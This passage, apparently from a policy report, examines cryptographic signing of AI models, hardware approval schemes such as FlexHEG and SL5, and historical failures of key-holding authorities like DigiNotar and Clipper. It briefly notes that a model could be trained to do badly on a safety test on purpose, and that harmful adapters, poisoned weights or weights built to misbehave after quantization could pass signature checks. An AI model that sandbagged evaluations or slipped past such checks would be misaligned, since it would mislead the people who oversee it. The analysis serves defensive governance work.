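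A certificate moves part of this trust to whoever issued it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the company's certificate from the same web service that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful user would keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier visit.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how publishers can use Sigstore to sign models without keeping a long-lived private key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, as people do when they log in to a website through Google. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a key to that account and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public record in which anyone can detect later changes. Users can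 still check the signature years later, because the log shows that the publisher made it while the certificate was valid. To check it, they enter the account name they expect and the company that runs the login.

| Option | Whom the user must trust | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The publisher, and whoever supplied the public key | The private key, or control of the place where users get the public key |
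| Certificate | The publisher and the certificate's issuer | The private key, or an issuer that certifies an impostor |
| Sigstore identity | The publisher, the login provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and the log | The publisher's login, or a dishonest login provider or certificate authority |

Sigstore requires trust in the most parties, but it also makes misuse easiest to notice. Its log lets a company discover that a rogue insider has released a model in the company's name, but only if somebody there reads the log. Sigstore argues that the log prevents such releases, which overstates what it does. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log records who signed a file but not which website distributed it.

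IBM has tried two of the options. Its *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to check Granite models up to version 4.2 against a Sigstore identity, with IBM running the login service. For models from version 5.0, users check a certificate that leads back to DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. DigiCert also certifies many other organisations, so a user who checks only that the certificate leads back to DigiCert could accept a model signed by another DigiCert customer. IBM therefore publishes the fingerprints of its own certificates for users to compare.

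None of these parties has much power to withhold a model. If DigiCert refused to serve a publisher, the publisher could switch to Sigstore or a bare key, and users could run the model unsigned in the meantime.

### Who signs, and who checks

Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, where signed models carry a badge. One of Nvidia's examples is a 131-gigabyte version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Nvidia's signature shows that this copy came from Nvidia, but a user would also need a signature from Meta to check whether it matches what Meta released.

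Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has tried automating more of the signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors upload models as usual and Kaggle signs each one through Sigstore in the uploader's name. This is convenient, and most small publishers would probably never sign anything otherwise. But Kaggle would then be the login provider, and an intruder who controlled its login system could sign models in any uploader's name. The log would record those signatures, so a real author who checked it could object.

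Hugging Face, the largest public collection of open models, offers a different, optional signing feature. According to its *Signing commits with GPG*, users can sign each change they make to a model's folder with GPG, an older signing tool, and upload the matching public key to their account. The site then marks the change as "Verified", while unsigned changes get no mark. Publishers can also put OMS signatures on Hugging Face as ordinary files beside the model. Cohere, a Canadian developer, does this for all its Command models there, according to its *Securing AI supply chains* (2025). IBM began signing there with Granite 4.0.

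Model signatures matter less to customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because these companies keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control. Customers receive only the model's answers, so they have no file to check against a signature. Google helped write the OMS format, and an Anthropic employee co-chairs CoSAI's technical committee, but customers still have to trust the company to say truthfully which model produced an answer. Signatures could help these companies check that their servers load the models they trained and not versions that an intruder has altered.

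*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a July 2026 study of how data centres load models, finds that publishers sign their models but companies running them still have to set up signature checks by hand. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an early version of a tool that automates these checks for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. It checks a model's signature before a program can use the model. Red Hat includes the tool in one of its products, but it runs the check only for programs that an administrator has labelled.

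With that tool, a company can already require signatures on the models its own computers run. Unlike with a rule set by a regulator, the company chooses which signers to accept and can change that choice.

### What a valid signature leaves open

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim identifies the exact files. A provenance claim describes how the model was made and from what data. A property claim can cover almost anything else, such as a test score. In all three cases, the signature proves who made the claim but not that the claim is true. CoSAI proposes that users choose whom to trust and stop trusting anyone they catch lying.

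A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe. If someone poisoned the training data, the publisher may sign the damaged model in good faith, and the signature will show only that the model hasn't changed since. Attackers can also get malicious files signed. CoSAI cites SolarWinds, a software company whose customers installed a malicious update in 2020. CoSAI tells publishers to test and validate their models as well as sign them.

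A signature also doesn't show that the model was trained well. CoSAI accepts that a signature doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher can validly sign a poor model, and the signature usually remains valid after the publisher finds a serious fault and releases a better version.

The signature also doesn't show whether the publisher had the right to distribute the model. A thief can remove a company's signature from a stolen model and add their own. CoSAI suggests that signing protects intellectual property, but its argument covers only the opposite case, in which someone tries to pass off a model as the work of a company that signs everything it releases. If a model causes harm, a signature proving that the company released exactly those files could help the injured person's case, so CoSAI's claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability"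 is hard to accept.

### The files people run

A developer's signature may be valid but not cover the file that people run. People who run open models on their own computers rarely use the weights as the developer released them. They use a quantized version, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but about 3.5 gigabytes at four bits, plus some extra numbers for scaling. Someone other than the developer usually does the conversion. It changes all the hashes, so the developer's signature no longer applies.

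The converter could sign the new file, but the signature would only show who converted it. A dishonest converter could insert a back door and still produce a valid signature. To check whether the small file was faithfully converted from the signed original, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often outsiders could do this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded collections on Hugging Face in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Two had no suitable weight file, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For each collection, Liu and Tsai looked for everything needed to repeat the conversion:

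- The original weights and any calibration data were obtainable for 148 of the 198. This count is generous, because for a fine-tuned model it accepts the weights of the parent model. If the collection itself had to include a full-precision version, the number fell to 111.
- The release of the conversion software appeared in 19 descriptions.
- The complete build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to build that software, appeared in none.

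By this standard, outsiders could verify none of the 198 files. That result sounds worse than it is, because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so every file was bound to fail that part of the test. Liu and Tsai therefore also tried to reproduce eight files from four collections, all by one publisher who documents the work unusually well. Using only the publisher's description, they matched one file. They then supplied two details that the description omitted, an arithmetic setting and the list of how many bits each part of the model gets. With these, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an x86 computer and five on an ARM computer. The one that failed on x86 came from an older software release, whose output also depended on the processor's instruction set.

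The arithmetic setting matters because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and computes 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.12. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 1.4 + 0.12 = 1.52, which it rounds to 1.5. If it does both operations together and rounds once, it gets 1.56, which it rounds to 1.6. Only some processors combine the operations by default. During quantization, such a difference can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers.

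Two honest people can therefore convert the same model and get different files, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could distinguish tampering from rounding. Their test could miss random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, or 3 million of the 1.5 billion in the model they used. It also missed a targeted change to the part of the model that represents words.

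Switching off combined operations made all four formats they tested come out identical on both kinds of processor. A standard measure of text prediction got worse by only 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. Liu and Tsai want anyone who converts a model to sign a manifest of everything used in the conversion, including the calibration data. When they tried to recompute that data for one model, they got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the final file. Even exact reproduction would not detect an attack in which the original weights behave well at full precision but badly after an honest conversion.

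This is a nuisance for someone who wants to know where a model came from. It is a bigger problem for a regulator that approves models, because a chip that requires approval would have to check the file it is about to run, so approving the developer's original would not be enough.

### From proof of origin to permission to run

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most developed version of approval signatures. Its design, FlexHEG, puts each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data to or from the AI chip passes through this processor, which can report on the AI chip's work or block work that breaks the rules.

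The rules could require an operating licence for general use. If the licence expired, the chip could fall back to a baseline ruleset instead of stopping completely. Petrie and colleagues compare this ruleset to a bill of rights because it would always allow certain kinds of computing. Chips in small clusters could run anything, while chips in larger clusters could still run specific workloads that authorities had signed as "safe", such as a particular model with particular safeguards or a common scientific simulation.

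In a large cluster, the guarantee processor would presumably hash the model and the program that runs it, check for a valid signature on those hashes, and let the work start if it found one. It would have to do the hashing itself, because otherwise the host computer could show it an approved model and load a different one.

If authorities signed most of the popular models, most chips used to answer users' questions could work without a licence. Only people developing new models would need one. A licensing office that lost its key or abused its power would do far less damage than in the earlier example, where every chip stopped within days. But the authority that signs workloads would gain influence over which models became popular, because approved models would run in any data centre while unapproved ones would need a licence.

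*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also requires signatures before code can run, but for a different purpose. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, protection strong enough to plausibly withstand the most capable national intelligence services. The preliminary draft, published in March, is for AI laboratories that want this protection by 2028 or 2029. It requires chips that work with a laboratory's most sensitive models to check a signature on all code before running it, including the small programs that carry out individual mathematical operations. The chips must also accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

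The laboratory decides which code to sign, to stop thieves from running a program that copies the weights out. Signing each program isn't quite enough. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could run several approved operations in an order that leaks data, so the chip may also need to check the sequence. They say today's chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on a protected area of the host computer's processor to verify code, while the draft standard calls for the AI chip to do this independently. The standard is voluntary and gives governments no say in which models run. Still, a chip that could meet it would have much of the technology needed to enforce government approval of models, and the main change would be whose key it accepted.

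A compliance-locked chip would make that change by refusing any model without signed proof that the model had met legal requirements, such as passing a test of whether it would help with biological weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how chips' security features could help countries verify each other's compliance with such rules. It concludes that many of the technologies it discusses still need building or serious testing, and it advises caution with any verification system that can also enforce rules. It also separates checking a rule from choosing a good one. A chip could confirm that a model scored below some limit on a test, but somebody would still have to show that the limit makes the world safer. A developer might also train a model to deliberately do badly on the test, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult open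 problem.

| Mechanism | Who would sign | What happens without a signature | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | The publisher | The user decides | In use at Nvidia, IBM and Cohere |
| Check before a cluster loads a model | Signers that the cluster's owner accepts | The model doesn't load | Software available, used by choice |
| Signed firmware | The chip maker | The firmware doesn't run | In use on Nvidia's GPUs |
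| SL5 code authentication | The laboratory | The code doesn't run | Draft standard that current chips don't fully meet |
| FlexHEG signed workloads | One or more authorities | The model needs a licence or a small cluster | Design only |
| Compliance-locked chip | A regulator or approved tester | The model doesn't run | Idea only |

### A hospital changes an approved model

Suppose chips with approval checks exist, and a national authority has approved a model whose weights fill 30 files. A hospital group fine-tunes the model, training it further on the group's own discharge letters so that it writes them in the house style. Ordinary fine-tuning slightly changes nearly every weight, so all 30 hashes change, the authority's signature no longer matches, and the hospital group's chips will not run the new model.

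A hash changes completely whether someone alters one of a model's weights or all of them, and whether the purpose is to improve the model's letter writing or to remove its refusal to help with weapons. The hash therefore can't show whether a change matters, so somebody has to decide whether the original approval still applies to the altered model.

Some fine-tuning methods leave the original model files unchanged and add a small file, called an adapter, that modifies the model's behaviour. The authority's signature on the original files would still be valid, so if the chip checked only those files, anyone could add a harmful adapter to an approved model. Spoczynski and Melara argue that a check has to cover the model, the adapter and the link between them. The authority would then have to decide whether to sign the adapter, as it does with a model, though the adapter is a much smaller file.

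The authority could test every new version itself, but it would need a large staff. Suppose developers submit 2,000 fine-tuned models a month and each takes an examiner three days. That is 6,000 days of work, which would require 300 examiners working 20 days a month. With only 100, the authority would test about 667 models a month, and the queue would grow by more than 1,300 a month. Automated tests would shorten the queue, but developers might tune their models only to pass them. Re-approval would also give the authority a say in every change to every model, including changes that raise no concerns.

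Quantization would multiply the number of files to sign. One of the small models that Liu and Tsai examined came in 23 quantized versions from a single publisher. If each of the 2,000 fine-tuned models also had 23, the authority would have 46,000 more files to sign each month. A computer could sign most of them without an examiner, by repeating each conversion from the approved weights and checking that the hashes match. The authority would still want to test some of the converted files, in case a developer had designed the weights to misbehave after conversion.

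Alternatively, the authority could give the hospital's software supplier a certificate to approve its own fine-tuned versions of certain models, on condition that it runs an agreed set of tests. The chip would then check the supplier's signature on the new model and the authority's signature on the supplier's certificate. CoSAI already recommends that developers link the signature on a modified model to the signature on its parent. FlexHEG chips could add evidence by signing a record of the data and the amount of computing used in fine-tuning. That record would help an inspector, but a limit on computing would be a poor test of safety, because very little training can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

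Delegation is faster but creates more keys to steal. If the authority appointed 40 suppliers and each had a 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The authority could limit the damage by restricting each supplier to particular models or uses. But if it withdrew a supplier's certificate, every hospital using that supplier's models could lose the use of them at once, whether or not its own model was faulty.

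The hospital might not need approval. Under FlexHEG's exemption for small clusters, 64 chips in a hospital basement could run any model if 64 was below the limit. The guarantee processors would have to confirm that the cluster was small and that its connection to the outside was too slow for it to join a bigger one. Petrie and colleagues argue that the exemption weakens security only slightly, since a determined criminal could get that much computing power elsewhere.

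The argument is more convincing for training than for running models. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and a slow connection prevents this. Copies of a finished model hardly need to communicate, so a hundred separate clusters of 64 chips could run a harmful model on 6,400 chips in total, and each cluster would qualify for the exemption. The exemption also wouldn't help a hospital that rents computing from a large cloud company. The company's cluster would be over the limit, so the hospital would have to apply, while hospitals with their own machines could experiment freely.

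### Approval that lasts and approval that lapses

Once the authority has approved the hospital's model, it needs to decide whether it can take the approval back.

Petrie and colleagues describe the signed workloads in the baseline ruleset as irrevocably allowed. The hospital could then plan for years ahead, because its model would keep running even if a later government wanted to switch it off or the signing office burned down. But the authority could not correct a mistake. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since people may discover how dangerous a model is only long after its release. They add that a flaw in the baseline ruleset would be hard to repair, because there would be no easy way to make owners install a new one.

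An authority that could never withdraw an approval would probably grant fewer of them. Officials would be blamed if a dangerous model ran forever, but few people would notice if they rejected a useful one. Permanent approval protects the hospital only after its model has been approved, and may make that approval harder to get.

The authority could revoke approvals by publishing a list of withdrawn ones for chips to check, but an owner who wanted to keep running a banned model could stop the list from reaching the chip. Giving each approval an expiry date avoids this problem, as it does for operating licences.

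The length of the approval determines who bears the risk. Suppose approvals last 90 days, with renewal dates spread evenly, and the authority discovers that a popular model gives detailed help with cyberattacks. If it stops renewing the model's approval, copies will keep running for 45 days on average, and some for the full 90. With seven-day approvals, the average is three and a half days. But a hospital with a seven-day approval could lose its model within a week because of a dispute with the authority, a technical failure or an official's mistake, and an appeal would probably take longer.

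Theft of the authority's signing key is worse when approvals are permanent. The thief could sign any model as safe, and retiring the key would cancel every genuine approval made with it. If approvals expired, the authority could move honest owners to a new key when they renewed, provided that chips stopped accepting the old one by a fixed date.

An authority could combine the two, giving permanent approval to weaker models that people have used for years without serious harm and 90-day approval to the strongest. The hospital could keep a permanently approved model in reserve in case its better one lost approval. This would work only if officials could tell which models will stay harmless. A model that is harmless alone may become harmful in five years, when someone connects it to better tools or combines it with other models, and nobody could then withdraw its approval.

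## What happened to earlier key-holding authorities

Nobody yet signs operating licences for AI chips or approvals for AI models, so nobody knows how an office that did so would behave after ten years of budget cuts and staff turnover. But other organisations have held keys that many strangers relied on, and official investigations and the organisations' own records show how five of these arrangements turned out.

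### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed Clipper, a telephone encryption chip that would keep calls private from everyone except officials with legal authority to listen. NIST, the US standards agency, approved the design as a voluntary standard in February 1994 (NIST 1994).

Each chip had its own permanent secret key. During a call, the chip encrypted that call's temporary key with its secret key and put the result in a small packet. It then encrypted the packet with a "family key" common to all the chips and sent it out. The government split each chip's secret key into two components and gave one to each of two "escrow agents". According to NIST, anyone who wanted to listen in needed both components.

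The agents were NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department, and an office of the Treasury. Using two agents protected callers against a corrupt clerk, or even a corrupt agency. It did much less for people who distrusted the government as a whole, because both departments answered to the president. The two agents were arguably one party for the purpose of judging whether a holder could act alone. Officials were aware of the problem, and NIST told the Senate that a working group was considering agents outside the cabinet departments.

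The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) points out that in ordinary escrow, everyone involved can see the terms and the law governs the agent's conduct. When the government asked for comments on Clipper, 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals complained that it had not announced the details of the system. The attorney general named the escrow agents only when NIST announced the system's approval, too late for the comments to consider them.

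Some of the commenters also wanted a way to enforce the end of a wiretap, because a Clipper chip's key still worked after the court order expired. Once the police had both components of the key, they could keep decrypting that phone's calls unless somebody made them delete it, and the owner could only be sure of stopping them by replacing the phone.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that Clipper users could keep the encryption while making the escrow useless to the police. Few people bought the phones AT&T had built around the chip, and the government moved on to other proposals without repairing the scheme. Theft of the escrowed keys played no part in the failure. Taxpayers and AT&T bore most of the cost. Nvidia now cites Clipper as a warning against kill switches.

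### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. A browser has a built-in list of such authorities and accepts a site's public key if any of them has certified it. DigiNotar was on the list, so it could vouch for any site, including those whose owners had never dealt with it.

An intruder reached DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. The intruder then issued 531 false certificates, including one for Google. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes almost two months of eavesdropping on email and web browsing in Iran. iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reported that up to 300,000 Iranian users may have been victims.

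DigiNotar detected the intrusion on 19 July, according to International Business Times' *DigiNotar Hackers Used 'Advanced Tools' for Intrusion, Report Says*, but didn't promptly tell its customers or the government. It revoked the false certificates it found but missed the one for Google, which came to public attention in late August when a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google help forum about a browser warning. Google's Chrome browser had rejected the certificate because it had its own record of which authorities Google used.

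Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days. Parts of the company's log files were missing, so nobody could be sure of finding every false certificate and blocking only those. Honest customers therefore lost valid certificates too, including the Dutch government, which took over DigiNotar's operations and asked Microsoft to delay its update in the Netherlands for a week while officials replaced their certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt before the end of September. The Iranians whose email the intruder could read had never chosen DigiNotar, and any claim they had against it was worth little.

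A full explanation of the breach took much longer than the repair. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), a 13-page interim report, went to DigiNotar on 5 September. The 101-page final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), went to the Dutch interior ministry 11 months later. Failures like this one led browser makers to require public logs of certificates.

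### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

When someone logs in to an online mailbox, the provider gives their browser a token, a signed message that identifies them. In 2016 Microsoft created a key to sign these tokens for its consumer services. By May 2023 a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, had a copy of the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official American inquiry, found that a separate flaw caused Microsoft's mail service for businesses and governments to accept tokens signed with the consumer key, so the group could open practically any mailbox on the service.

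The intruders chose their targets carefully, getting into the mail of 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts and taking about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. One victim was Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, whose department issues export licences for AI chips.

The State Department's security staff noticed odd activity in its mail systems on 15 June. The next day, an alarm they had written to catch unusual mailbox access went off several times. The alarm relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. The Commerce Department hadn't paid for it, and Microsoft had never collected the department's records, so Commerce couldn't fully assess the damage.

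The State Department contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June and had cleared the remaining credentials by 27 June. After that, Microsoft's systems no longer signed anything with the key, so any new token that carried its signature had to be a forgery, which helped investigators trace what the thieves were doing.

Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. Its staff changed consumer keys by hand, and they stopped doing so altogether after one change contributed to a major outage that year. This avoided another outage but left a seven-year-old key in use. Staff had no automatic warnings about aging keys.

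Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the thieves got the key, and by March 2024 it still didn't know. In September 2023 it had published a probable explanation, which it soon realised was inaccurate. It admitted this to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November but corrected the public statement only in March, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The victims suffered the immediate harm, and most of them could find out they were affected only if Microsoft told them.

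### Secure Boot on PCs

Microsoft also holds keys that help control which programs may run when a PC starts. This resembles secure boot on an Nvidia GPU, but several parties share the authority. Hicks explains in *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026* that the PC's manufacturer owns the top key. That key authorises a second one, which can change the lists of permitted and forbidden software. Microsoft supplies a certificate at this second level on most PCs, along with certificates for Windows and other companies' start-up software. Many versions of Linux therefore start on a new PC only because Microsoft has signed a small program that loads them.

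This gives Microsoft a good deal of influence over what PCs can run, but on most of them the owner can override it by switching Secure Boot off or adding other keys. A Linux developer whom Microsoft turned away could tell users to do that, though it would be a nuisance and many wouldn't bother.

The problem in 2026 was that three certificates Microsoft had issued in 2011 expired between June and October. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced by itelio (2025), the change affected other operating systems as well as all Windows systems released since 2012, except the 2025 Copilot+ PCs. The problem was foreseeable because every certificate contains its expiry date.

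According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a PC that missed the change still starts and works normally but can no longer receive security fixes for the software that runs before Windows. It gradually becomes less safe, whereas an AI chip with an expired operating licence would stop working.

Replacement certificates have existed since 2023. Microsoft sends them to most PCs automatically, but some PCs first need new firmware from their manufacturer. Notebookcheck reported that if the firmware can't accept the new certificates, the update may fail and leave the PC in what Microsoft calls a degraded security state. If the PC is old, the manufacturer may have stopped supporting it. So three years' notice and an automatic update system weren't enough to reach every machine.

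Microsoft used the change to limit what one key can approve. The old certificate for other companies' software covered both boot loaders, which start an operating system, and option ROMs, small programs built into add-in hardware such as graphics cards. Microsoft now has a separate certificate for each, so an owner can accept a graphics card's program without accepting every outside boot loader that Microsoft has signed.

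### The DNS root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use. Digital signatures protect its answers against forgery, in a chain that ends at a single root key. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates internet names, has its affiliate PTI manage the key, and publishes the records under the name IANA.

The root key signs a second, working key, which signs the data at the top of the domain name system, according to ICANN's *Inside the Room*. The American company Verisign uses the working key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows the root key to sign only the set of keys, not the addresses. But a thief could use the root key to approve a false working key and forge everything below that key.

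Copies of the root key are stored in tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from the internet's technical community who must not be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. The 14 officers named in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* come from 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and Iceland.

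PTI holds a signing ceremony about four times a year. It goes roughly as follows:

1. At least three of the site's seven officers attend. Each has a physical key to a deposit box inside the facility, and takes a smart card from the box.
2. Staff take a security module from its safe and start a signing computer with software that anyone can download and check.
3. Three officers insert their cards into the module, one at a time. The PIN is 11223344 for every card. IANA publishes it, because the protection comes from the cards and the people present.
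4. The module signs the working keys for a coming three-month period. Enough officers to make up the quorum must stay for as long as it is active.
5. Staff shut the module down and seal the equipment in numbered bags that show any tampering. The officers attest that the ceremony went properly.

The latest ceremony began at 1 p.m. on 12 November 2026 in Culpeper. ICANN broadcast it live, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras and the computer logs. PTI had set aside four and a half hours, plus the next day in case of trouble. The four signing logs have timestamps within 15 minutes of each other, so participants presumably spent the rest of the afternoon opening safes, checking seals and following the script. At the previous ceremony, in August, staff also destroyed two old security modules, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026)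 includes a certificate of their destruction.

Seven more volunteers hold shares of a recovery key, and five of them could help restore the root key from an encrypted backup if both sites lost their working equipment. The volunteers must prove every year that they still have their shares.

The officers can make secret misuse very difficult, but they probably couldn't stop PTI from using the key openly. The smart cards stay in PTI's building, the PIN is public, and the policy requires emergency procedures in case too few volunteers are available. If the officers refused to attend, staff could presumably break open the boxes. Both sites are also under American jurisdiction, regardless of the officers' nationalities. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, an earlier American government document, sketched a different system, in which several organisations would each hold a fragment of the root key.

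The root key's known problems have been delays and near misses. Each signature it makes lasts at most 21 days, and the policy normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. If the ceremonies stopped, the signatures would run out within months, and computers that check DNS signatures would start rejecting valid answers. When the pandemic kept officers from travelling in 2020, PTI changed the policy to let it prepare signatures further ahead and hold them back until needed. An operating-licence office could keep a similar reserve for honest owners without handing them the spare licences in advance.

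Changing the root key is slow because the public key is stored in many thousands of resolvers, the computers that look up names for users. The first change was due in October 2017, but ICANN postponed it by a year because of confusing signals about whether resolvers were ready, according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018). PTI generated another key in 2023 but abandoned it because the security modules protecting it had reached the end of their supported life and the key would have outlasted them, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*.

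PTI generated the present key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. Many resolvers automatically trust a new root key after seeing it for 30 days with the old key's signature. On 11 October 2026 the new key replaced the old one for signing. By then, ICANN had found that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted it. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan. It had received reports of trouble on some systems and was still assessing whether the change was connected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives 11 January 2027 as the date for revoking the old key, which had been used for signing for eight years. Resolver operators do most of the work in such a change, and if an operator gets it wrong, its users lose access to websites.

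### What carries over to AI chips and models

The time needed to replace a key depended largely on where the people relying on it had stored it.

| Key | Who raised the alarm | Where the trusted key was | Time to replace it | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip key | An outside researcher | In each chip | Never, short of a new chip | Taxpayers and AT&T |
| DigiNotar | A Gmail user in Iran | In web browsers | Days after exposure | Users in Iran, customers and the company |
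| Microsoft's 2016 key | The State Department | On Microsoft's servers | Eight days after the report | Microsoft's customers |
| Secure Boot certificates | Nobody had to, as the date was known | In each PC's firmware | About three years, with some PCs left out | PC makers and owners |
| DNS root key | Nobody had to, as the change was planned | In resolvers | 21 months from publication to use | Operators of resolvers |

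The last two were planned changes, so their times can't be compared directly with those of the emergencies. PTI could have switched keys sooner once most resolvers trusted the new one. Even so, Microsoft could fix its own servers in days but needed years to reach other people's PCs, and AI chips are even harder to reach if their owners don't want the fix.

Replacing keys regularly seems worth copying. Microsoft stopped changing its consumer keys after an outage, and thieves later used one that should have been retired. ICANN postponed its first key change but went through with it, and the second went more smoothly. A chip designer could do the same by wiring two public keys into each chip and locking away the second private key until the authority needed it. The chip would also have to permanently stop accepting the first key, perhaps by blowing a fuse, which owners of smuggled chips would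 resist.

Each key should also have a narrow purpose. Microsoft's consumer key did the most damage in a system that should never have accepted it. An authority that both licensed chips and approved models should use a separate key for each, and the chips would have to reject a key used for the wrong purpose. Splitting a key between two offices helps less if one politician can give orders to both, as with Clipper.

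The ceremony suits an authority that signs a few important things each year, such as certificates for working keys. It couldn't produce the thousands of licences per second that some chip designs need. If a ceremony certified a new working key every three months, a thief who stole one could use it for at most three months, provided the chips could detect that its certificate had expired. To do that, the chips would need a clock that their owner couldn't turn back.

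Forgery would be harder to detect than in the two thefts. The State Department and the Gmail user had good reason to complain because someone was attacking their mail. Someone who runs an AI chip on a forged licence benefits from the forgery and will keep quiet. An inspector might still catch the forgery by comparing the licence numbers recorded in the chip with the office's list, but only with access to the chip.

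The biggest difference from DigiNotar is that owners of chips with one public key fixed in the silicon could not switch to another authority. DigiNotar's customers could buy new certificates from any of the many other authorities that browsers already trusted, and keep their websites running.

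## Arguments for and against keeping control in few hands

Being able to switch to another authority helped DigiNotar's honest customers, but the same freedom would help a developer whom a chip supplier had refused for good reason. That is the basic case for keeping control over chips in few hands, and it rests on four claims:

1. Building dangerous AI takes a great deal of compute.
2. The chips for it pass through few hands.
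3. Whoever controls those points can tell when somebody is misusing chips, and can refuse or stop them.
4. They will use this power to make AI safer.

If all four claims are true, sharing control more widely would mainly help people who should not have the chips. The claim about motives matters most, because people with bad motives can do more harm with an effective power to refuse than with one that others can evade.

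### Concentration as a governance asset

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is the strongest recent statement of the case. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous.

Barnett describes a plan in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move every large cluster of chips into monitored data centres, verify one another's compliance and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Counting new chips is currently feasible because a few factories make nearly all of them. Barnett therefore calls the concentrated supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved", and wants governments to keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that would probably refuse inspection.

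The argument for keeping the supply chain narrow is that governments may be unable to reverse its spread if they later need to restrain AI. If they never need to, they have given up some competition and perhaps cheaper chips. Barnett rates losing track of chips as difficult to undo, and progress in algorithms or the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to undo. Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so Barnett recommends acting early. Even someone who expects AI to turn out well could accept this, much as they might buy fire insurance.

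This argument supports having few factories and data centres, but it doesn't follow that there should be few decision-makers. Inspectors from a dozen countries could watch the same factory, and Barnett's plan needs rival governments to check each other. One of the proposals goes further and would require new chips to prove their location "in order to function", which is close to an operating licence. Somebody would have to decide which locations are acceptable, and Barnett leaves open who that would be.

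### How much compute dangerous AI needs

Regulators often measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and 10²⁶ is a common threshold. Suppose a chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second. The run then needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days, and that many are hard to buy or hide. But better algorithms reduce the number needed every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gain at a factor of roughly two to six a year, while Barnett cites estimates from three to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a factor of about five, with a margin of error from two to ten, using Meta's first LLaMA models as a yardstick. The table shows how many chips would still be needed after three years.

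| Efficiency gain per year | Chips needed for the same result in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3,600 |
| 3 times | 1,100 |
| 6 times | 130 |
| 60 times | Less than one (a single chip would take two weeks) |

Chip controls would still be useful in the top row and almost useless in the bottom row, so their usefulness depends heavily on a number researchers know only roughly.

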